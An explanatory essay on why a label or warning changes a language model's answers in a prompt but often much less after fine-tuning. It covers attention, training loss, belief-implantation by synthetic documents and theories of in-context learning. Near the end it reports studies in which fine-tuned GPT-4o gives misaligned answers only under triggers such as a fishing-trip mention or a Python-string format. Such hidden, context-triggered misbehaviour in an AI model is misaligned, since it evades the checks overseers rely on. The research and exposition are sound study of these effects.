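# Why language models treat the same framing differently in a prompt and in training data

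## Background: reading a text and being trained on it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A text can influence the model through the prompt, which is the input the model responds to, or through training, which changes the model itself. Texts often include framing, which is anything that tells a reader how to take them, such as a named source, a hedge, a warning or an instruction. Framing in a prompt usually affects a model's answers in roughly the way it would affect a person's, but the same framing in training data often has much less effect. Developers use both prompts and training to make models safe, so they need to know which framing works in each.

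Take a document of two sentences:

> Notice: the next sentence is false. Bakers normally set the oven to 450 °F for a cake.

The cake claim is one of the falsehoods that Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted in language models in *Believe It or Not*. Cakes are usually baked at 350 °F. The notice was added here for illustration. A label is a piece of framing, like this notice, that is attached to one particular text. Later, somebody asks the model how hot the oven should be.

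### The document in the prompt

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every possible next one. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To produce an answer, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of weights.

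With the cake document in the prompt, the input consists of the notice, the claim and the question, in that order. Attention connects them. This is the operation by which the network builds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token out of the vectors of that token and the ones before it. Leaving out some details, the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

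Here $v_j$ is a vector that the network computes from token $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is a share between 0 and 1 that is larger when token $j$ is more relevant to token $i$. The network learns how to compute that relevance during training, and it repeats the operation over many layers. In the 2025 draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where the vector for "it" draws most heavily on "chicken" and "road". Similarly, the vector for "450" can draw on "false", and the vectors for the question can draw on both the notice and the claim.

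The sum stops at $j = i$, so no token draws on anything after it. If the notice came after the claim, the claim's own vectors would be the same as without the notice, although the question could still draw on both. When the notice comes before the claim, it influences the vectors of every token that follows. Chlon and Huang (2026) point out in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that an experimenter who wants to measure what a passage in the prompt contributes has to delete it and recompute every later vector. Hiding the passage from attention afterwards is not enough, because the later vectors already contain information from it.

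Learning from a prompt, called in-context learning, changes a model's answers but not its weights. As Jurafsky and Martin note, whatever the model learned from the prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

### The document in the training data

Training sets the weights. The model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it, and a number called the loss records how badly it did:

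$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. If the model gives "450" a probability of 0.01 where it occurs, that token adds 4.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing which direction of change in each weight would reduce it, then moving all the weights a small step in those directions. It repeats this with the next batch of text.

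Two features of this procedure matter for framing. First, the model predicts each token from the document's actual earlier tokens, even where its own guesses would have been different, which Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. Second, the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next in the document, and the formula has no term for whether a sentence is true.

When the model predicts "450" during training, the word "false" is among the earlier tokens, and attention can draw on it just as it would in a prompt. But when somebody later asks about the oven, the document is no longer in the context and only the changed weights remain. Those changes may make the claim more likely without making the model more likely to recall the notice.

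Chlon and Huang have a compact notation for the two routes. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $D$ for the document, $Q$ for the query and $\varnothing$ for an empty context. Then the model's prediction is

- with the document in the prompt: $p_{\theta_0}(Q \mid D)$
- after training on the document: $p_{\theta(D)}(Q \mid \varnothing)$

Once a model has been trained on a document, the document affects its output through the weights instead of the input. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) likens the prompt to an open-book exam and training to a closed-book one. The comparison is good as long as readers don't take it to mean that training stores a copy of the book.

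Developers usually pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs a great deal of memory, so many experimenters use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. As the machine-learning writer Raschka explains, LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and learns an update to it through two much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter reduces the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to about 131,000. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adapters perform about as well as full fine-tuning in most of the situations where developers train an already pretrained model. An experiment with adapters is therefore probably a fair guide to fine-tuning in general.

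Loss masking leaves chosen tokens out of the training loss. The model can still attend to them in the input, but it isn't trained to predict them. Instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, normally masks the request and counts only the response. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats this as a special case of weighting prompt and response tokens separately, with the weights set to 0 and 1 respectively. A developer who masked the notice in the cake document would train the model to produce the claim after such a notice, but would not train it to produce the notice.

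Slocum and colleagues combined most of these techniques. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on many generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 such documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained adapters on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They also put a short tag before each synthetic document and masked it. Without the tag and the web texts, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in response to unrelated questions.

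### Who says it, how sure they are, and what to do

The cake sentence could come with a source ("According to an oven manufacturer's leaflet, ..."), a hedge ("Some bakers suspect that ..."), a denial ("It is not true that ...") or an instruction ("Do not repeat the following sentence to customers.") instead of a notice of falsehood.

These framings call for different tests. After a denial, a model that takes the framing into account should answer as if it had never seen the claim, so an experimenter can check whether its answers match those it gave beforehand. A source is harder to test because the right response is a matter of degree. A leaflet deserves some credence and a cookery school perhaps more, so a more informative experiment attributes the same claim to both and compares the model's answers. An instruction not to repeat the claim doesn't indicate whether it is true, so a model could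 obey the instruction and still absorb the claim, planning every recipe around 450 °F.

The effect of an instruction also depends on whether it appears in a prompt or in training data, in a way that the effect of a denial does not. In a prompt, an instruction governs the reply that follows it. Developers put many standing instructions in the system prompt, which comes before every conversation. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. In an ordinary training document, no reply follows the instruction, so it is just more text to predict. It functions as an instruction only if the developer pairs it with a response that obeys it, as in instruction tuning.

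### "Belief" as a pattern in answers

Researchers in this field often write that a model "believes" a claim. Here the word refers only to a pattern in its answers. The belief rate is the share of a model's answers that treat the claim as true. To measure it, Slocum and colleagues put open questions to the model and had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. (They also tested how deep a belief goes, by challenging it and by examining the network's internal vectors.)

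The belief rate covers only the answers that took a side, because the judge skipped ambiguous ones. This matters most for claims about events after the model's training data ends. On open questions about those events, the original model declined to answer about half the time, and the fine-tuned model about a fifth of the time. The original model also agreed with many of the claims because they were plausible, so a belief rate of 60% means little without the same model's rate before it was fine-tuned on the document.

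The wording of the question can matter even more. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the same invented facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". Both copies could complete that sentence for more than 99% of the facts tested. Given the list entry "- Capital of X:", one copy produced the right capital 97.7% of the time and the other 0.0%. The copies differed only in their earlier training on other facts. The successful copy had been trained on those facts in five formats, such as questions and dialogues, and the other only on statements. The failing copy still scored zero after training on the invented facts for four times as long.

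This can mislead anyone studying labels. If a model trained on the cake document, including the notice, never mentions 450 °F, the notice may have worked, or the model may have learned the claim and the question failed to draw it out. Asking the question in several wordings helps to separate the two explanations, and so does training another copy of the model on the claim without the notice. The problem is probably less severe for large assistant models, whose instruction tuning has already covered many forms of request, but that is an extrapolation from a model with 410 million parameters.

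### What a fair comparison needs

An experimenter comparing the two routes should use the same model, text and questions for both. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) examined the common view that in-context learning copes better with unfamiliar data than fine-tuning does, and found that most earlier studies had prompted very large models and fine-tuned much smaller ones. A study might compare GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to RoBERTa-large, with 350 million. When Mosbach and colleagues gave both methods the same models and the same number of examples, the two generalized about equally well, and fine-tuning was often ahead. Their tasks were classification exercises, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the result applies more to learning a skill than to absorbing a claim.

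Ghosh and colleagues set out three requirements: a precisely defined task, equal data for prompting and fine-tuning, and a measure that means the same thing for both. They blame violations of these requirements for the contradictory results in the literature. Some of the studies that favoured prompting, for instance, had fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

The least obvious requirement concerns measurement. Ghosh and colleagues test whether a model, under a given method, assigns higher probability to correct strings than to slightly corrupted ones, and compare the two methods on how well they tell them apart. Comparing the loss on a test sentence directly would be hard to interpret, because one figure comes from new weights with no examples in the input and the other from old weights with a long input, so a gap could reflect the weights, the input or both. In the cake case, their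 approach would mean comparing the probabilities of "350" and "450" within each method before comparing the methods.

For facts, the closest matched comparison between prompting and training comes from Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the same invented facts either in the prompt or by fine-tuning, then scored it on the same test questions. In their main dataset, they replaced the real nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. The two conditions did not match exactly for the largest datasets, where the prompt held only about an eighth of the documents because longer prompts made the model's answers worse. The documents repeated one another, so less information was missing than that fraction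 suggests. They tested no other language model.

A study of labels also needs two versions of every text, one with the label and one without. Suppose the cake claim without the notice produced a belief rate of 90% both in the prompt and after training, and adding the notice cut the rate to 10% in the prompt but only to 70% after training. The notice would then lower belief by 80 percentage points in the prompt and by 20 after training. Without the unlabeled version, a high belief rate after training could just mean that training is a stronger way to implant claims, whatever the label.

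Slocum and colleagues compared prompting with training. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the best one for each claim. For training, they used their 40,000 documents. The comparison shows how persuasive each method can be when someone tunes it to persuade, but not what the same sentence with the same label does in a prompt and in training data.

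## Does reading a prompt amount to a step of gradient descent?

Some theorists hold that a model that reads examples in its prompt computes roughly what it would have computed after a few gradient steps on those examples. If this held for language models in general, the notice in the cake document should have about as much effect in training as in a prompt. The best evidence for the theory comes from a much simpler problem, where the two computations match exactly.

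### One gradient step inside an attention layer

The problem is linear regression, here with a single weight $w$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $wx$. Take two examples, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, which a weight of 2 would fit perfectly. Start from $w = 0$ and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

At $w = 0$ the slope of the loss is $(0-2)\times 1 + (0-4)\times 2 = -10$. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves the weight against the slope, to $0 - 0.1 \times (-10) = 1$. For a new input of 3, the updated model predicts 3. (The right answer is 6, so one step gets halfway there.)

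Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how an attention layer can reach the same prediction with its weights frozen. They treat each pair as one token and use linear attention, which leaves out the operation that converts relevance scores into shares between 0 and 1. The relevance of a pair is then just its own input times the new input, and the pair contributes its output in that proportion:

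$$0.1 \times \big[\,2 \times (1 \times 3) + 4 \times (2 \times 3)\,\big] = 0.1 \times 30 = 3$$

The two routes agree for any numbers, because they do the same multiplications in a different order. From a starting weight of zero, the gradient step produces the weight $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the prediction multiplies that by $x$. The attention layer computes $\eta\sum_i y_i (x_i x)$ directly. (The original construction averages the errors instead of summing them, so its step size here would be 0.2.)

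More layers give more steps. The first layer also rewrites the examples by subtracting the new weight's prediction from each output, so $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ become $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. A second layer takes a step on these new examples, which adds 0.5 to the implied weight and raises the prediction to 4.5, the same as two ordinary gradient steps give.

A construction only shows that suitable settings exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also checked whether training produces them. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. Apart from a rescaling, the trained layer had the same settings as the construction, and it still behaved like one gradient step on inputs larger than any in training. This was probably not a coincidence, since *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) cites a proof that the best possible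 single layer of this kind performs one preconditioned gradient step, which is a step scaled by different amounts in different directions. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched an improved variant of it. The match was worse with ordinary attention than with linear attention.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) independently reached a similar result in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* They proved that a transformer, the attention-based network behind most language models, can use a fixed number of layers to compute the prediction after one gradient step on one example, and that it can also carry out one step of an exact solution method. When they trained a 16-layer model on noiseless problems with eight inputs, its predictions were much closer to those of ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting weights directly, than to those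 of a single gradient step. For the two pairs above, least squares gives a weight of 2 and a prediction of 6. So even for regression, "one gradient step" describes very small networks well but larger ones less well.

### What a label can do in such a layer

Neither paper considers labels. The argument in this subsection is an inference from the construction, not a published result.

In the sum above, the first pair contributes 0.6 to the prediction and the second contributes 2.4. Suppose the prompt also contains a label, a token meaning "the second pair is false". A layer that took this into account would predict 0.6, so the label would have to contribute −2.4. If the second pair had been $(2, 10)$, it would have contributed 6, and the same label would have had to contribute −6. But the layer computes the label's contribution from the label and the new input alone, so that contribution can't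 change with the second pair.

The general formula has the same limitation. Write $q$ for the vector that represents the query, and $k$ and $v$ for the vectors that determine a token's relevance and its content. With a claim $c$ and a label $\ell$ in the prompt, a single linear attention layer adds up

$$(k_c \cdot q)\,v_c + (k_\ell \cdot q)\,v_\ell$$

and no term involves both the claim and the label. The label adds something of its own and leaves the claim's term exactly as it was. Ordinary attention differs a little, because the shares have to sum to 1. A label then takes some share away from every other token, but it takes the same proportion from each, so it can't single out the false one. A later part of the network could respond to the label and the claim together, but it would receive them already added up, and with several claims in the prompt it would often be hard to recover which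 one the label referred to.

To take a label into account, the network therefore has to combine it with the pair it describes in some layer before the one that does the regression. That earlier layer has to use the label to change the second pair's token, for instance by shrinking its content to zero. The later layer can then take its gradient step as usual, on data that effectively no longer includes the false pair.

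Some evidence suggests that trained networks prepare their data like this. In another experiment, von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, which is closer to how text works. A two-layer network matched only one gradient step. Its first layer began to combine each input with the output next to it shortly before the network's performance jumped to that level. They interpret this as the first layer assembling the pairs and the second learning from them. They used ordinary attention in the first layer because they couldn't get a purely linear network to learn the task.

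Processing a label would be similar preparation, and a large language model has dozens of layers in which to do it. If something like gradient descent does happen inside the model, it learns from data the model has already processed in this way.

### Any prompt as a change of weights

Most prompts are not lists of number pairs, and the cake document certainly isn't. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a theorem that covers any prompt at all; the form given here is from the June 2026 version. In each block of a transformer, attention hands its result to a small feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. For a query token $x$, let $A(x)$ be the result of attention without the prompt, $A(C, x)$ the result with the prompt $C$, and $\delta A$ the difference between them. Provided $A(x)$ isn't zero, one can delete the prompt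 and get the same output by adding this matrix to $W$:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

An implicit weight update is the change in weights that would have the same effect on one output as the prompt has. The model never computes it. The update is a matrix of rank 1, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row, and it is the smallest change that would give the rest of the network the same numbers as the prompt does.

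A two-dimensional example makes the formula easy to check. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(x) = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(C,x) = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The prompt has shifted the attention result by $\delta A = (0, 1)$, so $W\,\delta A = (0, 2)$. Dividing by $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2 = 4$ gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

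The old weights with the prompt give $W A(C,x) = (2, 2)$, and the new weights without the prompt give the same result, $(W + \Delta W)A(x) = (2, 2)$.

Now put a second query to the same model with the same prompt. Suppose attention gives $(0, 1)$ without the prompt and $(1, 1)$ with it. The prompt should change the result from $(0, 2)$ to $(1, 2)$. The first update doesn't do this. It multiplies $(0, 1)$ by zero, because that vector is at right angles to $(2, 0)$, and the result stays at $(0, 2)$ as if there had been no prompt. The second query needs an update of its own, which the formula gives as

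$$\Delta W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the general case too, an update has no effect on any input orthogonal to $A(x)$, and the formula has to be applied again for each query.

Real transformers also add the input of each sub-layer back to its output, which requires a second correction, to a bias vector. With that included, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million when Dherin and colleagues compared them in a ten-layer transformer trained on regression. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to the designs of current open models, many of which have no bias vectors. They tested it on Google's Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. Without the prompt, the patched model produced nearly the same probabilities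 as the original model did with it. But they had to compute new patches for every token the model generated. They also point out that infinitely many other updates would have given the same output.

Fine-tuning is different because it makes one change to the weights, which then applies to every later query. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, for transformers in general, no single fixed update can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly, but one can approximate it. On regression problems with a single-block transformer, they fitted one update to the exact updates for up to 100 queries, and it worked better on other queries as the number of fitted queries grew. Reproducing the effect of a page of text, with its warnings and exceptions, is a much harder problem, and a toy regression model is little guide to whether a fixed update could do it.

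The theorem also holds whatever the attention layers do, and even for a network with random weights. Suppose one model connects the notice to the claim about cakes and another ignores the notice. In the first, $\delta A$ reflects a claim marked as false, and in the second it reflects an ordinary claim. The formula turns either $\delta A$ into a rank-1 update, so it gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

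### Why the gradient-descent form proves little

If one adds the tokens of a prompt one at a time, the formula gives a sequence of updates, each a little different from the last. Dherin and colleagues show that this sequence has the form of gradient descent, with a step size of $1/\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$ and a loss that changes at every step. They also note that any sequence of additive changes can be written in this form, so the result is only weak evidence for the theory.

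To see why, take a single weight that goes from 0 to 3 and then to 1 for no reason. For the first change, define the loss as $-3w$. Its slope is −3 everywhere, so a gradient step of size 1 adds 3. For the second, define the loss as $2w$, and the same size step subtracts 2. Both changes are now steps of gradient descent, although nobody was minimizing anything. The same method works for matrices. If the change at step $i$ is $G_i$ and the step size is $h$, the loss $-\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{\top}W)/h$ produces it.

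The result is still informative. Each update depends on how much one more token changes the output of attention, so a token that changes nothing produces no update. For linear attention with suitable weights, the seemingly arbitrary loss becomes the ordinary squared error, and reading the whole prompt amounts to exactly one gradient step on it, as in the worked example with the two pairs. Dherin and colleagues also compared the implicit updates with real ones. They fine-tuned a transformer's feed-forward weights on the same regression examples that it could read in its prompt, and found that both kinds of update reduced the test error at a similar rate and pointed in similar directions. This is real evidence, but it comes from a model trained only on regression problems.

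### Tests on pretrained language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) argues that the literature conflates two claims. The first is that some transformer can simulate gradient descent on some task. The second is that language models trained on ordinary text actually do so. The regression results support the first claim, and they come from networks trained on exactly the kind of problem they were then tested on.

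For the second claim, they used LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and four text classification tasks. They showed the model up to eight examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. The model's ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning was also less accurate than prompting. On a news classification task, it reached 42% with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

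The gap in accuracy is the weaker part of this evidence. Training a model with seven billion weights for 200 passes over eight examples risks overfitting, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, and Mosbach and colleagues found no such disadvantage for fine-tuning in their matched comparison. Shen and colleagues' argument from sparsity isn't decisive either. In the regression construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's actual matrices are much denser. But the construction only requires certain products of matrices to have the right values, and denser matrices can have the same products.

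The effect of order is harder to reconcile with gradient descent. A gradient step on a whole batch of examples gives the same result regardless of their order, whereas reordering the examples in a prompt often changes the answer. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that gradient descent can also be applied to the examples one after another, in which case order matters there too. That is correct, but Shen and colleagues also tested two common methods that update on examples in sequence, and prompting was still clearly more sensitive to order than either.

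Deutch and colleagues gave their own reasons to doubt a 2023 claim by Dai and colleagues that reading examples resembles fine-tuning the language model itself. Dai and colleagues had supported the claim with measurements on GPT-style models. One measure compares the direction in which prompting changes the output of attention in each layer with the direction in which fine-tuning changes it, and a perfect match scores 1. Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in how the measure scaled its vectors, which allowed two sets of random noise to score 0.25. After correcting this, they ran the same test on an untrained network. Such a network can't learn from its prompt, so it should score lower than a trained one, but both scored about 0.09 averaged over five datasets. On a second measure, which compares attention patterns, the trained model scored higher on average, at 0.22 against 0.15, but not on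 every dataset.

Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural reason for the mismatch. When a model reads a prompt, the change in any layer depends only on the layers below it. When gradient descent updates a layer, the change also depends on the layers above it, because the error is passed back from the end of the network. They designed a version of gradient descent that removes this dependence on higher layers by having each layer predict the next token itself and learn only from that prediction. It resembled prompting more closely, but the average score on the first measure only rose from 0.10 to 0.17. These measures assume that the correspondence holds layer by layer, and the experiments used one model with 1.3 billion weights, so the results don't rule out a looser resemblance.

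### The rival account: inference about the document

Another theory starts from what a model has to do to predict text well. Web documents have a consistent subject and purpose, and a model that works these out from the first few lines can predict the rest better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that a model treats a prompt in the same way. It infers the hidden concept that the examples share, and answers accordingly. The standard Bayesian formula, which *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) gives as an integral, looks like this for a list of separate concepts $z$ and a prompt $D$:

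$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\; p(z \mid D)$$

The model predicts the answer $y$ to a question $x$ by averaging the predictions under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt.

To test this, Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts of this kind. Transformers trained on it learned from examples in their prompts and were sensitive to the order of the examples, as real language models are. The same was true of LSTMs, an older type of network without attention layers. So learning from a prompt doesn't depend on the attention construction described above, although transformers might still use it. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several later papers that reach similar conclusions under weaker assumptions.

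On this account, a label is evidence about what kind of document the model is reading. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of documents about baking are reliable and 95% of their claims are true. The other 10% are collections of common mistakes, and only 5% of their claims are true. With no other information, a claim has an 86% chance of being true. Now suppose that a notice such as "the next sentence is false" appears in one in 1,000 reliable documents but in half of the collections of mistakes. After reading the notice, a Bayesian would conclude that the document has a 98% chance of being a collection of mistakes and that the claim has about a 7% chance of being true.

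So the Bayesian account gives a reason to expect labels to work in prompts, at least when the pretraining data contain enough similar notices next to false sentences. It gives no comparable reason for fine-tuning. The formula describes what a model with fixed weights computes from its input. An ideal reasoner would draw the same conclusion from a document however it received it, but gradient descent only makes the training tokens more probable, and nothing in the formula implies that the outcome matches what Bayes' rule would say about the claim. (This application to labels is again an inference; Xie and colleagues wrote about examples of tasks.)

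There is also evidence against the Bayesian account. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes work by Falck and colleagues, who tested language models for the martingale property. Roughly, this means that a learner's forecast should stay the same on average after it imagines one more example drawn from its own predictions. Any Bayesian learner has this property when the order of the examples carries no information. Language models violated it, and Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' in-context learning isn't Bayesian. It might still be approximately Bayesian, which would be enough for the argument about labels.

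The two theories also conflict less than their names suggest, because the Bayesian theory describes the answer a model reaches and the gradient descent theory describes how it gets there. In regression with normally distributed weights and noise, ridge regression gives the Bayesian answer, and repeated gradient steps can approach that answer. Akyürek and colleagues found that larger trained networks came closer to the Bayesian answer.

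### One law for prompts and weights

In October 2026, Chlon and Huang tried to put both kinds of learning on the same scale. They measure what a document is worth by the bits it saves on a question the model hasn't seen. If the document raises the probability of the right answer from 1/8 to 1/2, for example, it saves two bits. On average, whether the model reads the document or trains on it, the saving is

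$$\text{bits saved} = \text{bits stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

The bits stored are the information about the answer that the model retains, either in the internal state it computes from the prompt or in its changed weights. Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, for instance about the format of answers. This correction can help even if the document contains nothing about the question, which is how Chlon and Huang explain why examples with random answers still improve performance. Decoding loss is the part of the potential saving that the model loses by making poor use of what it has stored.

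The law is exact for every model because it follows from rearranging logarithms. For the same reason, it doesn't determine how large the terms are in a given case, so a label can have quite different effects through two routes that both satisfy it. The law does help locate the difference. Chlon and Huang argue that fine-tuning at high numerical precision usually preserves the information in a document that would fit in a prompt, so any gap between the routes is mostly decoding loss. For the cake document, this would mean that the trained weights still contain a trace of the notice, but a plain question about ovens doesn't elicit it. This is a hypothesis, because their experiments don't include labels.

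By another method, they also arrive at the contrast that Dherin and colleagues drew between a prompt's update, which differs for every query, and the fixed update of fine-tuning. How much the fixed update helps with a question $Q$ depends on a ratio of gradients:

$$r = \frac{g_Q \cdot g_D}{g_D \cdot g_D}$$

Here $g_D$ is the direction of weight change that makes the document more probable, and $g_Q$ is the direction that makes the right answer to the question more probable. When plain gradient descent improves the model's prediction of the document by one bit, it improves its prediction of the answer by $r$ bits. If the two directions are at right angles, training on the document doesn't help with the question. Chlon and Huang give a fact and its reversal as an example. This limit doesn't apply to a prompt, because the model can work out how the document bears on the question after it has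 seen both.

One of their experiments counts against the idea that the two routes are equivalent, even in the kind of task that suits it best. They trained a small transformer to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt, then compared reading new examples with fine-tuning on them. When all the examples fitted in the prompt, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model's predictions worse, and reading did better by between 2.7 and 7.0 bits per query. Fine-tuning overtook reading only when there were many more examples than the prompt could hold (128 for a prompt with room for 8). So a network can be good at something that resembles gradient descent even when actual gradient descent on its own weights makes its predictions worse.

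### Does the theory predict equal treatment of framing?

Reading a prompt doesn't amount to a step of gradient descent, mainly because the term means different things in the regression work and in fine-tuning, as Deutch and colleagues point out. In the regression work, the step updates a very simple function, such as $wx$, that the network represents internally while its own weights stay the same. In fine-tuning, the step updates the network's own weights to reduce its error in predicting every token of the document, including the tokens of a claim that the document calls false. A model reading a prompt could discount the labeled claim in earlier layers before taking the first kind of step, but fine-tuning on the document would still push the model towards the claim.

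Models would treat a framing the same way in a prompt and in training data under a much stronger hypothesis, that reading a document has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model on it. Dai and colleagues proposed this version for language models, and it has the least support. The evidence against it isn't conclusive, since it comes from two older, fairly small models and a handful of classification tasks. But nobody has shown that it holds for any language model, and the theorem about implicit updates can't establish it, because the theorem is true both of models that take labels into account and of models that don't. An experiment in which a warning works in a prompt but fails in training data would contradict this strong hypothesis, but not the regression results.

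## What a gradient step does with a label

Fine-tuning on the cake document makes a model more likely to write "450 °F" after the notice. It may also make the model more likely to write it without the notice, depending on which weights change. A toy model with two weights can produce both outcomes. This model is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature.

### Two weights that share the change

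Suppose the model only ever chooses between stating the false temperature, with probability $p$, and stating the true one. Its log-odds of stating the false one are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,x$$

where $x$ is 1 if the label is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight $a$ is the model's general tendency to state the claim, and $b$ is what the label adds. Log-odds of −4 mean a probability of about 2%, 0 means 50% and 4 means 98%. Start at $a=-4$ and $b=0$, so that the model rarely states the claim and the label makes no difference.

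Every training document consists of the notice followed by the claim. The loss on each is $-\log p$, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta a = \Delta b = \eta\,(1-p)$$

The changes are equal because a labeled document involves only the sum $a+b$. If training continues until the sum has risen from −4 to 4, each weight rises by 4, giving $a=0$ and $b=4$. The model then states the claim 98% of the time after the notice and 50% of the time without it, up from 2%.

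The training data don't require this. Any pair of weights that adds up to 4 fits the labeled documents equally well, including $a=-4$ and $b=8$, which would leave the unlabeled answer at 2%. Gradient descent ends at $(0, 4)$ because that is the closest of these points to where it started. Chlon and Huang's ratio $r$ is one half here, because the document's gradient points along $(1,1)$ and the unlabeled question's along $(1,0)$.

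### Adding unlabeled text that states the truth

Now suppose we add documents that have no notice, and 98.2% of them state the true temperature, while 98.2% of the labeled documents state the false one. The few exceptions keep the weights from growing without limit. Only $a=-4$ and $b=8$ give both groups the right probabilities, so the model makes the false claim likely only when the label is present.

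At first $a$ rises almost as fast as $b$, because the model already predicts the unlabeled documents well, so their gradients are small. With equal numbers of labeled and unlabeled documents and small steps, the unlabeled probability climbs to about 17% before it returns to 2%. Stopping early would therefore leave more leakage here, whereas with labeled documents alone every further step increases it.

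The best evidence for this variant involves topics and formats instead of labels. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested for emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that follows from narrow bad examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were normal. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% for a road trip. The harmless recipes seem to have taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with fish, much as the unlabeled documents teach a model to associate the claim with the notice.

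A small share of contrasting documents may be enough for a model to tie a behavior to its context. In the toy model, the proportions of the two kinds of document affect how long training takes but not where the minimum lies. Training GPT-4o on insecure code alone makes it misaligned on many unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under the standard test, but 25% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string.

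### A label that already predicts the text

If training again uses only labeled documents but starts with $b=8$, the notice already makes the model state the claim 98% of the time. The error is 0.018 instead of 0.982, so the first step moves $a$ about 55 times less than before. Psychologists call the equivalent effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that comes with the light.

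In general, if training stops when $a+b=4$, then $a$ ends at minus half the starting value of $b$:

| Starting $b$ | Claim with the label, before training | Claim without the label, after training |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.03% | 88% |
| 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% |
| 8 | 98% | 2% |

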